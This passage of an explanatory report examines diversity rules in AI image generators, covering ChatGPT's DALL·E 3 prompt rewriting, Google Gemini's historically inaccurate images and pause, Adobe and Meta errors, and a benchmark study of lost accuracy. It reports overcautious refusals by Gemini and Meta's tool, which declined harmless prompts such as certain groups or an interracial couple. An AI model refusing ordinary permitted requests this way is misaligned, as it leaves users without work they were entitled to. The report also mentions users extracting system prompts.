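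That clause also replaced the target announced in 2022, which was to reflect the world's population, with equal shares. The rule listed Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White as examples of descents. "Caucasian" and "White" usually mean the same thing, so if ChatGPT had treated the examples as a complete list and drawn evenly from it, white people would have appeared a third of the time, the other listed groups a sixth each, and East Asian people not at all.

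Conitzer and Leben use American doctors to show how much the choice of target matters. Black people are about 14 percent of the US population and 6 percent of its doctors. Equal shares for the five racial groups in the US census would make 20 percent of generated doctors Black. Without correction, the share might fall below 6 percent, because Black doctors could be even rarer in the training images than in the profession. Conitzer and Leben consider a group's share of the population and its share of the profession the best candidates for a target. They object to equal shares because a trait found in 1 percent of the population could end up in 20 percent of the pictures, though they allow that someone could defend equal shares as compensation for past unfairness.

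It is also doubtful that a language model can follow an instruction about probability. A user in *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, had asked for a girl named Kate making pizza with her friends. In the rewritten prompt, Kate was Caucasian and her four friends were Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle-Eastern. If a program had drawn five descents at random from the six words in the rule, the chance of getting each of these groups exactly once would have been about 3 percent:

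5! × (2/6) × (1/6)⁴ ≈ 0.03

The rewriter seems to have gone through a list instead, and it put one child from each of five groups in a single kitchen, although the rule was meant to produce variety across many pictures. This is one example, which the user posted because it looked strange. The version of the rule that a commenter gave for the developer interface also lacked the clause about equal probability, so GPT-4 may have chosen the five groups without it.

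The same rewrite also described Kate as a girl "who shall remain anonymous", although she was an invented child with no privacy to protect. ChatGPT was apparently following another instruction to remove the names of specific people, even when it didn't recognize them.

Other users in the thread defended the rewriting. One argued that biased training data made it the "least bad option" until better data became available, and accepted the occasional South Asian dark elf as a minor drawback. ChatGPT was instructed not to change the origins of fictional characters, so if the example is real, the instruction didn't always work.

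### Four prompts under the published rules

The rules conflict on some prompts. The examples below come from applying the rules by hand, not from images ChatGPT drew, and GPT-4 may have resolved any of these conflicts sensibly.

The rules were written for prompts like "a nurse". They name occupations as an area where bias has been common and forbid making everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. Under the October wording, four female nurses would break the rule, but three women and one man would satisfy it, as would one woman and three men. Another clause tells ChatGPT to keep its choices "grounded in reality", which would mean making most of the nurses women if reality means the workforce.

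The December wording gives even less guidance. One picture of one nurse can't contain a mix of genders, and the clause about equal probability covers only descent. If ChatGPT described a woman every time, the replies together would violate the rule even though each one looked realistic. Neither version specifies how often the nurse should be a man. Since a nurse of either gender is factually plausible, the worst likely result is a gender mix that nobody chose.

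Adding demographic words to the prompt "the signers of the Declaration of Independence" can make the image wrong, because the signers were all white men. The rules contain an exemption for the origins of fictional characters but none for historical people. Only two general phrases guard against this error, one requiring ChatGPT to preserve the intent of the original prompt and the other requiring its choices to be grounded in reality.

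The second phrase is weaker than it sounds, because the example immediately after it is that people in an occupation should not all be the same gender or race. ChatGPT's main instruction about accuracy is therefore paired with an example about variety. Variety is usually accurate for nurses and doctors, but for the signers accuracy and variety conflict, and nothing in the text establishes which takes priority.

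A separate rule about real people makes the problem worse. ChatGPT must replace references to specific people with generic descriptions that reveal their gender and physique but nothing else about their identity, including race. If ChatGPT applied this rule to the signers, it could describe them as a group of eighteenth-century politicians, which removes the clearest evidence that they were white. The diversity rule would then require ChatGPT to specify a descent for each of them. If every entry on the December list were equally likely to be chosen, a group of five would be all white about once in 243 attempts.

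ChatGPT did not always remove race when it rewrote prompts. In one example from OpenAI's system card, Nelson Mandela became a "well-respected elderly black politician". In another, LeBron James became "a professional basketball player", which left his race to the image model. ChatGPT might also have refused to draw the signers, because the rules prohibit images of politicians and other public figures. An accurate picture, a racially mixed group and a refusal are therefore all consistent with the instructions.

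The prompt "a family in Lagos" doesn't mention race, but most families in Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, are Black. A realistic choice would be to describe a Black or Nigerian family. Under the December wording, ChatGPT must also give every descent an equal chance and assign one to each person. If it drew separately for each member of a family of four, all four would be Black about once in 1,300 attempts. It would probably choose one descent for the whole family, since relatives tend to look alike, but an even draw from the list would still make the family Black only one time in six.

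The rules don't cover places, so accuracy again depends on the phrase "grounded in reality". This case is less clear than that of the signers, because some families of other backgrounds do live in Lagos. But a user who saw a South Asian family, then a Hispanic one, then a white one would reasonably conclude that the city had no effect on the images.

A picture of a Lagos family could show the right race and still be a stereotype. Naik found that DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew "an office in Ethiopia" as much poorer than the offices an image search returned. Both systems' default pictures of everyday events also differed especially sharply from their pictures of the same events in Nigeria. DALL·E 3 may have had similar biases, and a rule about descent and gender does not prevent run-down streets or bare rooms.

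The diversity rule should not affect a prompt such as "a cat", since it tells ChatGPT to adjust only descriptions of humans. Willison's requests suggest that ChatGPT usually followed this limit. Given "a super posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco F1", it wrote four prompts with yachts, race cars and a well-groomed pelican, but added no people.

The rules also required long, detailed descriptions of more than three sentences in October and about 100 words by late November. To describe a cat on a chair at that length, ChatGPT has to invent a room, a garden or possibly an owner. The diversity rule applies only to people, but if ChatGPT adds an owner, it must give that owner a race and a gender. OpenAI had seen something similar in the early tests, when the system put people into scenes that didn't call for them.

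### The rule disappears in January 2024

Conitzer found in January 2024 that the diversity rule was gone from ChatGPT's system prompt, about a month after Leben had extracted it. Conitzer and Leben report "obvious effects" on the images, illustrated with pictures of a group of basketball players and a group of scientists, but two pictures can't show how large the effect was. Conitzer and Leben don't know why OpenAI removed the rule, and nothing the company had published about DALL·E 3 explains it.

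The instructions they extracted on February 15, 2024, were mostly about copyright and the likenesses of real people. Rule 8, previously the diversity rule, was now about copyrighted characters. The rule about public figures now covered only people the user named, so a request for the signers as a group would no longer clearly trigger it. ChatGPT was still told to match a named person's gender and physique, again with no mention of race.

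The rule may have remained elsewhere after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Developers reached DALL·E 3 through a separate interface with its own rewriting step, and the wording users posted for that step differed from ChatGPT's. OpenAI could also have moved the correction to a part of the system that users couldn't read. In any case, *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025) reports that the people in DALL·E's later pictures were mostly young and white.

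Conitzer and Leben see a case for having no such instructions, since everyone could then see the bias in the training data. They also point out that written instructions have an advantage, because outsiders can read them and find their weaknesses. Users had been able to do this with DALL·E 3 because OpenAI made little effort to hide the text. OpenAI had already removed its rule from ChatGPT before the public controversy over Google Gemini's historical images in February 2024, so that controversy can't have been the reason.

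## Gemini's historical images and the pause of February 2024

Google's image generator also corrected for skewed defaults, and the resulting errors caused a political controversy within weeks of its launch. Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on February 1, according to its post *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). It renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later (SiliconANGLE, *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies*, 2024). The main launch announcement, Google's *Bard's latest updates*, promised "wide-ranging visuals" from its Imagen 2 model. It described filters against violent or sexual content and pictures of named people, but did not mention any attempt to vary the race or gender of the people shown.

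Google had reasons to expect trouble. In 2022 its researchers decided against a public demo of the first Imagen, partly over concerns about "social and cultural exclusion and bias", according to AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*. Employees who tested the Gemini generator before its release found that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. They asked for more time and urged Google to block images of people altogether, but Google launched the feature with people included, according to Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), which summarizes a Wired investigation.

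### The images that spread

In the week of February 19, a former Google employee posted on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. The post showed ordinary requests, such as "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman", that had returned mostly or only people of color. In *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (The Verge, February 21), Robertson reported that right-wing accounts had taken up the complaint and begun requesting images of historical groups. The images that then went viral included Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, according to Michigan Public (2024).

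AP could not verify which prompts had produced the viral images. Anyone could have asked for a diverse group and left that request out of the post, so journalists' own tests are better evidence. One of Robertson's colleagues asked for "a German soldier from 1943" and got what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Gemini responded to a request for "a US senator from the 1800s" with what appeared to be three women of color and an Asian American man. No woman served in the Senate until 1922. Two Black men served in the 1870s, so an accurate set of senators would be almost entirely white.

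The same tests contradict the most sweeping accounts. Robertson's images of the Founding Fathers showed almost only white men, and two of the American women looked white. Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, wrote that people had ridiculed Gemini for not generating any white Nazis, yet The Verge's set of soldiers included one white soldier. Results can vary between attempts, so both descriptions could be true of different attempts. A count over many attempts with the same prompt is missing.

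Users also reported that Gemini sometimes refused requests for images of white people while accepting the same requests for Black people, according to Gizmodo. In The Verge's tests, Gemini drew Vikings for one reporter but not another, and it refused to draw "an American president from the 1800s". Google announced the same day that it was working to improve its historical images immediately, so some of these refusals may have been temporary measures.

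### Google's response in February

In its first statement, on February 21, Google said that showing a wide range of people was usually good because people around the world used Gemini, but that the feature was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, added that Google designed its image generation to "reflect our global user base", according to Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. He said Google would continue to do this for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, and would adjust the feature for historical ones.

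That target resembles the one OpenAI announced in 2022, which was to reflect the world's population. Making an exception for history would fix the images of the senators but not of the Swedish woman. She is a present-day person in a particular country, so the world's population is the wrong reference distribution for her.

On February 22, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people and promised an improved version "soon". The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, gave the company's fullest explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that Google would improve the feature "significantly" and test it extensively before turning it back on, but warned that Gemini might still occasionally produce embarrassing or offensive results.

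The following week, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a conference in Barcelona that the company hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", RTÉ reported. He said the push for variety was well intended but that Google had applied it "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'* (2024).

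On February 27, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". The memo also covered written answers, including one that compared Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. Pichai promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Michigan Public reported that he had pledged a relaunch within weeks. But in the full text, published in Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024), Pichai gave no date and said Google would work on the problem "for however long it takes".

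### Two failures and their combined effect

Raghavan admitted two failures. The first was that Google's push for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". His examples imply two exceptions that Google should have made. One is for traits the user states, as in "a white veterinarian with a dog". The other is for people in a particular cultural or historical context, where the prompt implies their race or gender without stating it. OpenAI's 2022 technique had only the exception for stated traits.

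The second failure was that the model became "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan did not name any of these prompts. AP found on February 23 that Gemini would not draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square, but Google had turned off images of people the day before. Protests are hard to draw without people, so these refusals are weak evidence of what Gemini had refused earlier. But one reply mentioned the "trivialization of sensitive topics", which suggests that at least some of the refusals had another cause.

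Together, the two failures could treat requests for different groups very unequally. Suppose that Gemini shows five racial groups equally often when a user asks for "a doctor". Suppose also that it refuses 60 percent of requests for "a white doctor" and 5 percent of requests for "a Black doctor", and gets the rest right (all of these figures are invented). The chance of getting the desired picture is then:

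| The user wants | Asking for "a doctor" | Naming the race |
|---|---|---|
| A white doctor | 20% | 40% |
| A Black doctor | 20% | 95% |

Users could have asked for a white doctor if Gemini had only pushed for variety. If it had only refused too much, its uncorrected default would probably have shown white doctors to anyone who typed "a doctor". Because it did both, neither prompt worked well for getting a white doctor, and the result can look like a ban on images of white people even if nobody wrote such a rule.

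This explanation depends on Gemini having refused requests for white people more often than requests for others. Users reported that it did, but Google published no figures and gave no reason. Raghavan wrote only that the company had not wanted Gemini to refuse images of "any particular group". One guess is that the model had learned to treat a request for only white people as an attempt to exclude everyone else. Sending matched requests for several groups, many times each, would have measured the difference, but nobody outside Google could run that test after February 22.

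### "Tuning" and the reports of prompt rewriting

In his post, Raghavan attributes the first failure to "tuning", which could mean further training of the model or, more loosely, adjusting the instructions and filters around it. He does not mention rewriting users' prompts. The claim that Gemini did so came from outsiders.

Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reported that Gemini was rewriting prompts to add diversity, as ChatGPT had done for DALL·E 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) made the same comparison but said only that Google "appears" to use such a mechanism. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, instead blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers.

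The text that came with the images supports the rewriting theory. Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) argues that some of it hinted at secret changes to the prompt. In Robertson's test, Gemini introduced its results as images of "diverse US senators from the 1800s", although the request had not included the word "diverse". The chat model could have added the word when it presented the images, but the word was more likely already in the prompt it had written. Quillette also argues that an unguided process would not learn what Nazi uniforms looked like and then draw the soldiers as African.

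Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) describes a more direct test using ImageFX, a Google tool that used Imagen 2 without the Gemini chatbot. Prompts about medieval England produced images of historically plausible people, which suggests that the error arose before the prompt reached the image model. However, the test was informal, and ImageFX may have had different controls.

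Gemini's descriptions of its own behavior are much weaker evidence. The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think the Google Gemini AI Story Can't Get Any* reports that the chatbot, after some prodding, replied that it had added words such as "diverse" and "South Asian" to a request for a leprechaun. A language model can invent an answer like this, especially when a user keeps pressing for one.

The most detailed account comes from unnamed employees quoted in Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, a Pirate Wires article that is fiercely critical of the company. By this account, Gemini passed each image request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts. Google had trained the smaller model on examples written by a third language model using a diversity policy several pages long. A request for an auto mechanic might become requests for an Asian mechanic in overalls, a Black woman holding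 a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. The image model then checked these prompts against the safety policy, generated the images and checked those too.

If this account is right, "tuning" and "prompt rewriting" could describe the same control, since Google would have tuned a model to rewrite prompts. It would also suggest how an exception for historical prompts could get lost. The smaller model learned from examples of rewritten prompts, so it would leave a prompt about senators alone only if enough examples showed historical prompts left unchanged. If the examples were mostly about mechanics and doctors, even a clear exception for history in the policy would not help. Google has not confirmed this account, and Solana's sources did not describe the examples.

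### The return of images of people

On May 15, 12 weeks after the pause, Creative Collaboration's *Google still hasn't fixed Gemini's biased image generator* (2024), a repost of a TechCrunch article, reported that the feature was still off. In late August, Google announced the feature's return, along with a new image model, Imagen 3. All users would get Imagen 3, but only paying users who wrote in English could generate images of people at first, according to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*. Google planned to add more users and languages gradually.

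Google had said it would significantly improve the feature and test it extensively before bringing it back. In *New in Gemini*, the August announcement, Google says it had made technical improvements and used better evaluation sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles". These measures closely match the list in Pichai's memo, so Google probably did much of the work it had promised. The announcement claims "significant progress" on images of people but includes no results for them. Its sample pictures show a dragon, a ball gown, a mountain landscape, an abstract painting and a rose petal.

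The announcement therefore doesn't show whether Google met its first condition. The company had never defined "significantly", for example as a maximum share of historical prompts that Gemini could get wrong. OpenAI had at least published scores for different versions of its rewriting step. The new image model also makes before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret, because a more accurate picture of a senator could come from Imagen 3 or from a better scope condition.

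The relaunched feature excluded photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. That would rule out a picture of a family with young children, whatever the family's race.

### Similar errors at Adobe and Meta

Two other companies' products made similar mistakes that spring. On March 1, Axios tested Meta's Imagine, the image generator in Instagram and Facebook messages, for *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024). Two weeks later, Albergotti described tests of Adobe's image generator in Semafor's *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (2024). On April 3, Sato reported in The Verge's *Meta's AI image generator can't imagine an Asian man* that Meta's generator almost never drew an Asian person with a white partner or friend. The table compares some of the results with Google's two failures.

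| Product | Request | Result | Compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | German soldiers in 1945 | Black soldiers | Same error |
| Adobe Firefly | Founding Fathers | Black men and women added | Same error |
| Adobe Firefly | An old white man as a comic book character | One old white man, plus a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman | Variety despite a stated race and gender |
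| Meta Imagine | A group of popes | Black popes | Same error |
| Meta Imagine | People in American colonial times | A group of Asian women | Wrong for the period, but not varied |
| Meta Imagine | Professional American football players | Only women | Usual default reversed |
| Meta AI | An Asian man and his white wife | Two Asian people | Opposite error |
| Meta AI | An interracial couple | Refusal | Like Google's second failure |

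Firefly was making this error before Gemini's image feature existed. Albergotti found that Adobe customers had complained about it in May 2023, including one who was making a comic and kept getting a "diverse" mix instead of an elderly white man. Adobe responded that Firefly was not meant for photorealistic depictions of real or historical events, but admitted that the images were "inadvertently off base". It said it could fix such problems by retraining or adjusting filters. Adobe's first point does not excuse the error in the comic, because the character was fictional and the user had specified his race and gender.

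Albergotti thinks the error is inherent in the technology, because Adobe's and Google's generators both made it despite very different training data and company cultures. Adobe used only stock, openly licensed and public domain images. But it seems more likely that both companies had added a similar correction. Uncorrected generators had tended to show too many white men, and Tom's Guide got plausible medieval people from Imagen 2 when it bypassed Gemini.

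Meta's results in March were less consistent. The colonial group and the football players were skewed in an unusual direction and showed no variety in the traits that Axios described. Raghavan had said that a prompt for football players should produce a range of people, and a set of only women fails that standard just as a set of only men would. Meta did not immediately comment on Axios's results, so it isn't known whether an instruction, a filter or the model itself caused them.

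Meta had also blocked some words in its image generator, Imagine, including "Nazi" and "slave". Blocking "Nazi" prevents some images of racially diverse Nazis, but it also prevents accurate ones. Word blocks are also easy to get around. Imagine would not respond to "pope", for instance, but it drew "a group of popes".

### The couples Meta's generator could not draw

Sato tried dozens of prompts such as "Asian man and white wife" and "Asian woman and Caucasian husband". Only one attempt produced an East Asian person with a white person, and it showed a young Asian woman with a noticeably older white man. Asking for friends instead of couples did not help. PetaPixel's *Meta's AI Image Generator Is Horrible at Generating Mixed-Race Couples* (2024) repeated the test and also got Asian couples.

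VentureBeat's *Meta's image generator has a problem with some mixed-race couples and friends* calls this the reverse of Gemini's problem. That is true of racial variety, which Gemini added where it didn't belong and Meta's tool left out when users asked for it. But in both cases the user asked for a white person and the image didn't show one, so a critic who counted only missing white people might attribute both errors to the same bias.

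CNN's tests show that the problem also occurred when neither person requested was white. Thorbecke reports in *Meta's AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples* that a request for a Black woman and her Asian friend produced two Black women. Sato's request for an "Asian woman with Black friend" had produced two Asian women. In both cases, both people shown were of the race named first. The same happened when CNN requested a Black woman with a white husband and got Black couples.

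OpenAI had seen a similar effect with DALL·E 3's guitarist and violinist. The model seems to have trouble matching each description to the right person, and training images in which most couples consist of two people who look alike would make this worse. A diversity instruction is an unlikely cause, because it should have produced more mixed couples.

Small changes in wording could also change the result. "African American friend" worked for Sato where "Black friend" had failed, and CNN got an accurate image of a Black Jewish man and his Asian wife. With so few attempts, some of these differences may be due to chance. But mixed couples are not an obscure subject, as Thorbecke cites census figures showing that about 19 percent of married opposite-sex couples in the US were interracial in 2022.

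The images also contained stereotypes. Sato found that the tool almost always depicted "Asian" people as light-skinned and East Asian, always made the women young, and gave South Asian women sari-like clothing without being asked. These familiar skewed defaults appeared a month after Axios had caught the company's product overcorrecting.

The day after Sato's report, Meta's image generator returned an error message for simple requests such as "Asian man in suit", including the same request for a Latino or African American man. The requests worked again about 40 minutes later, according to The Verge's *AI-generated Asians were briefly unavailable on Instagram* (2024), but the tool still drew two Asian people when asked for an Asian man and a white woman. Meta gave no explanation, so it is unclear whether the errors came from an attempted repair.

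### What critics thought had gone wrong

Many critics considered Gemini's images evidence of bias against white people. Musk, who owns X and has a competing AI company, accused Google of "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming", according to AP. Solana wrote that the real problem was Gemini's erasure of white people from human history, and that the team behind it mistakenly thought the offense was depicting Black and Asian people as Nazis. In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees blame a company culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of excellence.

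Thompson at first accused Google of being so timid that it would falsify history to avoid bad press. After seeing Gemini's written answers, which included a refusal to help promote meat, Thompson decided that the cause was political conviction. Thompson then called for Google to remove the people responsible, possibly including Pichai. The written answers matter to this argument because a missing scope condition in an image tool would not explain them.

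Other critics saw the images as the result of a crude fix for a real problem. Platformer pointed out that Google often doesn't know who is using Gemini or whom they expect to see, so offering a range of people raises the chance that the user will like one of the images. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant". He thought the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it in the time available. Robertson objected that showing women of color in the nineteenth-century Senate hides the discrimination that kept them out, a concern that had little to do with the treatment of white people today.

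The two sides also disagreed about whether Google should have seen the errors coming. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, thought it probably had not, according to Tom's Guide. The statistician Nate Silver replied to that kind of excuse, in a post quoted by Thompson, that a request for Vikings or hockey players is "the base case, not an edge case". Silver has the better argument, since a few dozen historical prompts would have exposed the error before launch. Solana's sources claim that people had warned the team about "overdiversification". If they are right, Google failed to act on the warnings, and Quillette was mistaken in asking why nobody had pointed out the problem earlier.

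Adobe's Firefly is the best evidence against explaining the images by Google's culture alone. Albergotti describes Adobe as a more traditional company that was never a center of employee activism, yet Firefly made the same mistakes nine months before Gemini. Culture could still help explain why Google released Gemini's image generator with these flaws, since a team that feared headlines about dark-skinned "rapists" had more reason to test for too little variety than for too much. But the images by themselves don't show that anyone wanted to remove white people from history.

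A few critics thought the argument about accuracy missed the point. Gilliard asked whether there is any right way for Google to create fake images of Nazis. Phan's *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* placed the outcry in a longer culture war over diversity programs in the technology industry. Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators, was disappointed by Raghavan's warning about future errors and told AP that accurate or inoffensive results should be "a fairly low bar" for a company with so much data.

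US Senator Lummis's office published a letter asking whether Google would put factual accuracy ahead of ideology in future models. The programmer John Carmack wrote in a post quoted by The Decoder that companies should publish the instructions and filters that guide their systems and "proudly stand behind" them. Google explained its mistake but did not publish the rule that had caused it.

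## What diversity instructions cost in historical accuracy

The journalists who tested Gemini each tried only a few historical prompts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on two other image generators in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They asked for pictures of people from real historical events, with and without an instruction to make the people diverse, and compared the results with who actually took part. They named their benchmark DoFaiR, for "demographic factuality representation".

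### Building an answer key for history

Wan and colleagues first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, list famous events. Each request specified a period between 1700 and 2024, one of six parts of the world, and the race or gender of most participants. GPT-4o also named groups of participants in each event, then wrote search queries about them, which software used to retrieve passages from Wikipedia. GPT-4o used these passages to identify every race or gender that took part and which one was dominant, meaning the most numerous.

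Wan and colleagues discarded duplicates and unsupported answers, then trimmed the rest to 600 entries for race and 156 for gender. Two student volunteers checked 130 of these entries and judged about 93 percent of the labels correct.

The image generators were DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2. The basic prompt asked for the faces of representative people in a group, such as the delegates at a congress. One diversity instruction, adapted from Bianchi and colleagues, added "from diverse racial groups" or the equivalent for gender. The other, from a 2022 paper by Bansal and colleagues, added "if all individuals can be" such a delegate "irrespective of their skin color or races". Read literally, the second instruction applies only to events in which anyone could take part, which excludes many historical events.

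A program called FairFace then found the faces in each picture and labeled each face with one of seven racial groups and one of two genders.

### How the scores work

The main accuracy score checks every possible group, whether or not it appears in the picture:

involved accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / all possible groups

Another score, dominant accuracy, applies the same formula to the most common group only. A third measures whether the picture is more or less diverse than the event was:

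divergence = (number of groups shown − number of groups in the event) / all possible groups

Suppose a fictional trade congress in 1790 had mostly white delegates and a few Indian ones. Without a diversity instruction, an image generator draws six white people. With one, it draws two white people, one person who looks Indian, one who looks Black, one who looks East Asian and one who looks Latino.

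| | Six white people | Five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Involved accuracy | (1 + 5) / 7 ≈ 86% | (2 + 2) / 7 ≈ 57% |
| Dominant accuracy | 7 / 7 = 100% | 7 / 7 = 100% |
| Divergence | (1 − 2) / 7 ≈ −14% | (5 − 2) / 7 ≈ +43% |

The fourth score, called F1, is a weighted average of two parts, one for the groups that took part and one for those that did not. For the groups that took part, the formula is

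F1 = 2 × correctly shown / (2 × correctly shown + wrongly shown + wrongly left out)

The second picture scores 4 / (4 + 3 + 0) ≈ 57 percent on this part. It scores the same on the other part, which uses the number of groups correctly left out in place of the number correctly shown. In the results, F1 mostly rises and falls with involved accuracy, so the comparisons below use involved accuracy.

The all-white picture scores much higher on involved accuracy, even though it leaves out the Indian delegates, because it has one error and the other picture has three. The formula penalizes a missing group and an added group equally, and it counts a group as shown if the picture includes a single face from that group.

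Many of the real groups included people of more than one race. The race entries list 2.3 racial groups on average, so a generator that always correctly drew only the dominant one would score about 82 percent. No version that Wan and colleagues tested scored that high on race.

### What the instructions changed

The table shows involved accuracy in percent.

| | No added instruction | "Diverse groups" | "Irrespective of" |
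|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, race | 64.9 | 56.6 | 56.4 |
| DALL·E 3, gender | 78.4 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, race | 63.7 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, gender | 71.8 | 71.7 | 70.7 |

Both generators made many mistakes without any added instruction, and more with one. DALL·E 3's score on race fell by about 8 points with either wording, so the word "if" in the second instruction did not visibly reduce the loss. Stable Diffusion's score fell less, perhaps because it follows written instructions less closely.

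Wan and colleagues summarize the cost as a 181.66 percent increase in divergence and an 11.03 percent decrease in accuracy. The first figure is a relative change, and it covers only DALL·E 3. Divergence for race rose from 19.0 percent to 28.4 and 31.0 percent with the two instructions. For gender it rose from 5.2 percent to 21.3 and 21.1 percent. The relative increases average out to the published figure:

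(49.8 + 63.4 + 308.6 + 304.8) / 4 ≈ 181.7 percent

Gender accounts for most of this, because its divergence started so low that a rise of 16 points quadrupled it. The average increase was 13.4 percentage points.

The accuracy figure is also a relative drop, but it is harder to reproduce. DALL·E 3's involved accuracy fell by 8.0 points on average, or 11.35 percent of its starting value. The published 11.03 percent matches only one of the four comparisons, gender with the "irrespective of" wording. Wan and colleagues may have reported that comparison by mistake, though the difference is too small to matter.

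The race scores also show what kind of mistake the instructions caused, because accuracy depends on the sum of the groups wrongly added and wrongly left out, while divergence depends on the difference between them. Without an added instruction, DALL·E 3's pictures included an average of about 1.9 racial groups that didn't belong and left out about 0.6 that did. With an instruction, they wrongly included 2.5 or 2.6 and left out 0.4 or 0.5. The instructions therefore mostly added groups that were historically out of place and did little to restore those the generator had left out.

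DALL·E 3's images became more diverse in 54.7 percent of the race cases, averaged over the two wordings. The accuracy score fell in 63.8 percent of those cases, but not in the remaining third or so.

### Reasons to doubt the exact numbers

The gender results have problems that the race results do not. Stable Diffusion's four gender scores for the "diverse groups" wording all match DALL·E 3's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Wan and colleagues also list men as participants in 158 of the 156 gender entries, which is impossible.

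The counts also conflict with the results. The 156 entries have 272 labels for men and women out of a possible 312, so if every picture showed both genders, divergence would be (312 − 272) / 312, or about 13 percent. The published scores go above 21 percent. Unless Wan and colleagues left many pictures out of the scoring, either the counts or the scores are wrong. The 181.66 percent figure shouldn't be relied on, since most of it comes from gender. The increases of 50 and 63 percent for race are more reliable.

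The race figures have a different weakness, because software often misreads race from faces. In *Fact-or-Fair*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had three people label 100 generated images and compared their labels with FairFace's. The software was wrong about gender 1.87 percent of the time and about race 19.63 percent of the time. If a picture shows eight people of one race and each has a 20 percent chance of being misread, FairFace will find at least one extra group more than 80 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83). Some of the 1.9 wrongly added groups in DALL·E 3's uninstructed pictures are therefore probably classification errors. The same software classified the pictures made with and without instructions, so the difference between the two figures is more reliable than either figure alone.

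FairFace's seven race categories also fit some of the history badly. Wan and colleagues chose 100 race entries from Australia, but FairFace has no category for Aboriginal Australians. It has none for Native Americans either.

The answer key is also limited by the historical record. If the Wikipedia passages don't mention that a few Black sailors were present at an event, the answer key will probably count them as absent, and a picture that includes them will lose points. Such sources are most likely to omit small minorities. The volunteers who checked the labels were students familiar with language research, not historians.

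The DALL·E 3 baseline may also have included diversity instructions. Wan and colleagues used OpenAI's developer interface, which rewrote prompts and may have added words about race or gender. And when a prompt asks for people "from diverse racial groups", a generator that draws them is following the prompt. The test measures the loss of historical accuracy from adding such a phrase to every historical prompt, as a company does when its rule doesn't limit which prompts get the phrase.

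### Looking up the facts first

Wan and colleagues also tested a remedy called fact-augmented intervention, which keeps the diversity instruction but adds historical facts to the prompt. Before the image model generates anything, a language model answers a question such as "What was the racial makeup of the delegates?" and turns its answer into an instruction for the image model. The language model answers from what it learned in training in one version, and with the help of passages retrieved from Wikipedia in the other.

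Both versions were compared with simply telling the language model to "think step by step". The table shows DALL·E 3's involved accuracy in percent, with a separate column for each diversity instruction.

| | Race, "diverse groups" | Race, "irrespective of" | Gender, "diverse groups" | Gender, "irrespective of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.9 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Instruction + step-by-step reasoning | 64.8 | 62.9 | 70.0 | 71.8 |
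| Instruction + recalled facts | 66.1 | 60.9 | 80.2 | 78.1 |
| Instruction + retrieved facts | 68.6 | 69.5 | 77.5 | 79.3 |

Retrieval worked best for race, where it raised accuracy by 12 to 13 points over the diversity instruction alone. Wan and colleagues conclude that their remedy does better than no diversity instruction, but it did so in only five of the eight comparisons. The worst result came from recalling facts about race with the "irrespective of" wording, which left accuracy 4 points lower than with no instruction.

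Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the accuracy lost on race but little or none of that lost on gender. In some cases the language model identified that only men had taken part in an event, then planned a more diverse image anyway, because the instruction called for diversity and didn't give historical fact priority. The rules for DALL·E 3 extracted from ChatGPT didn't give it priority either.

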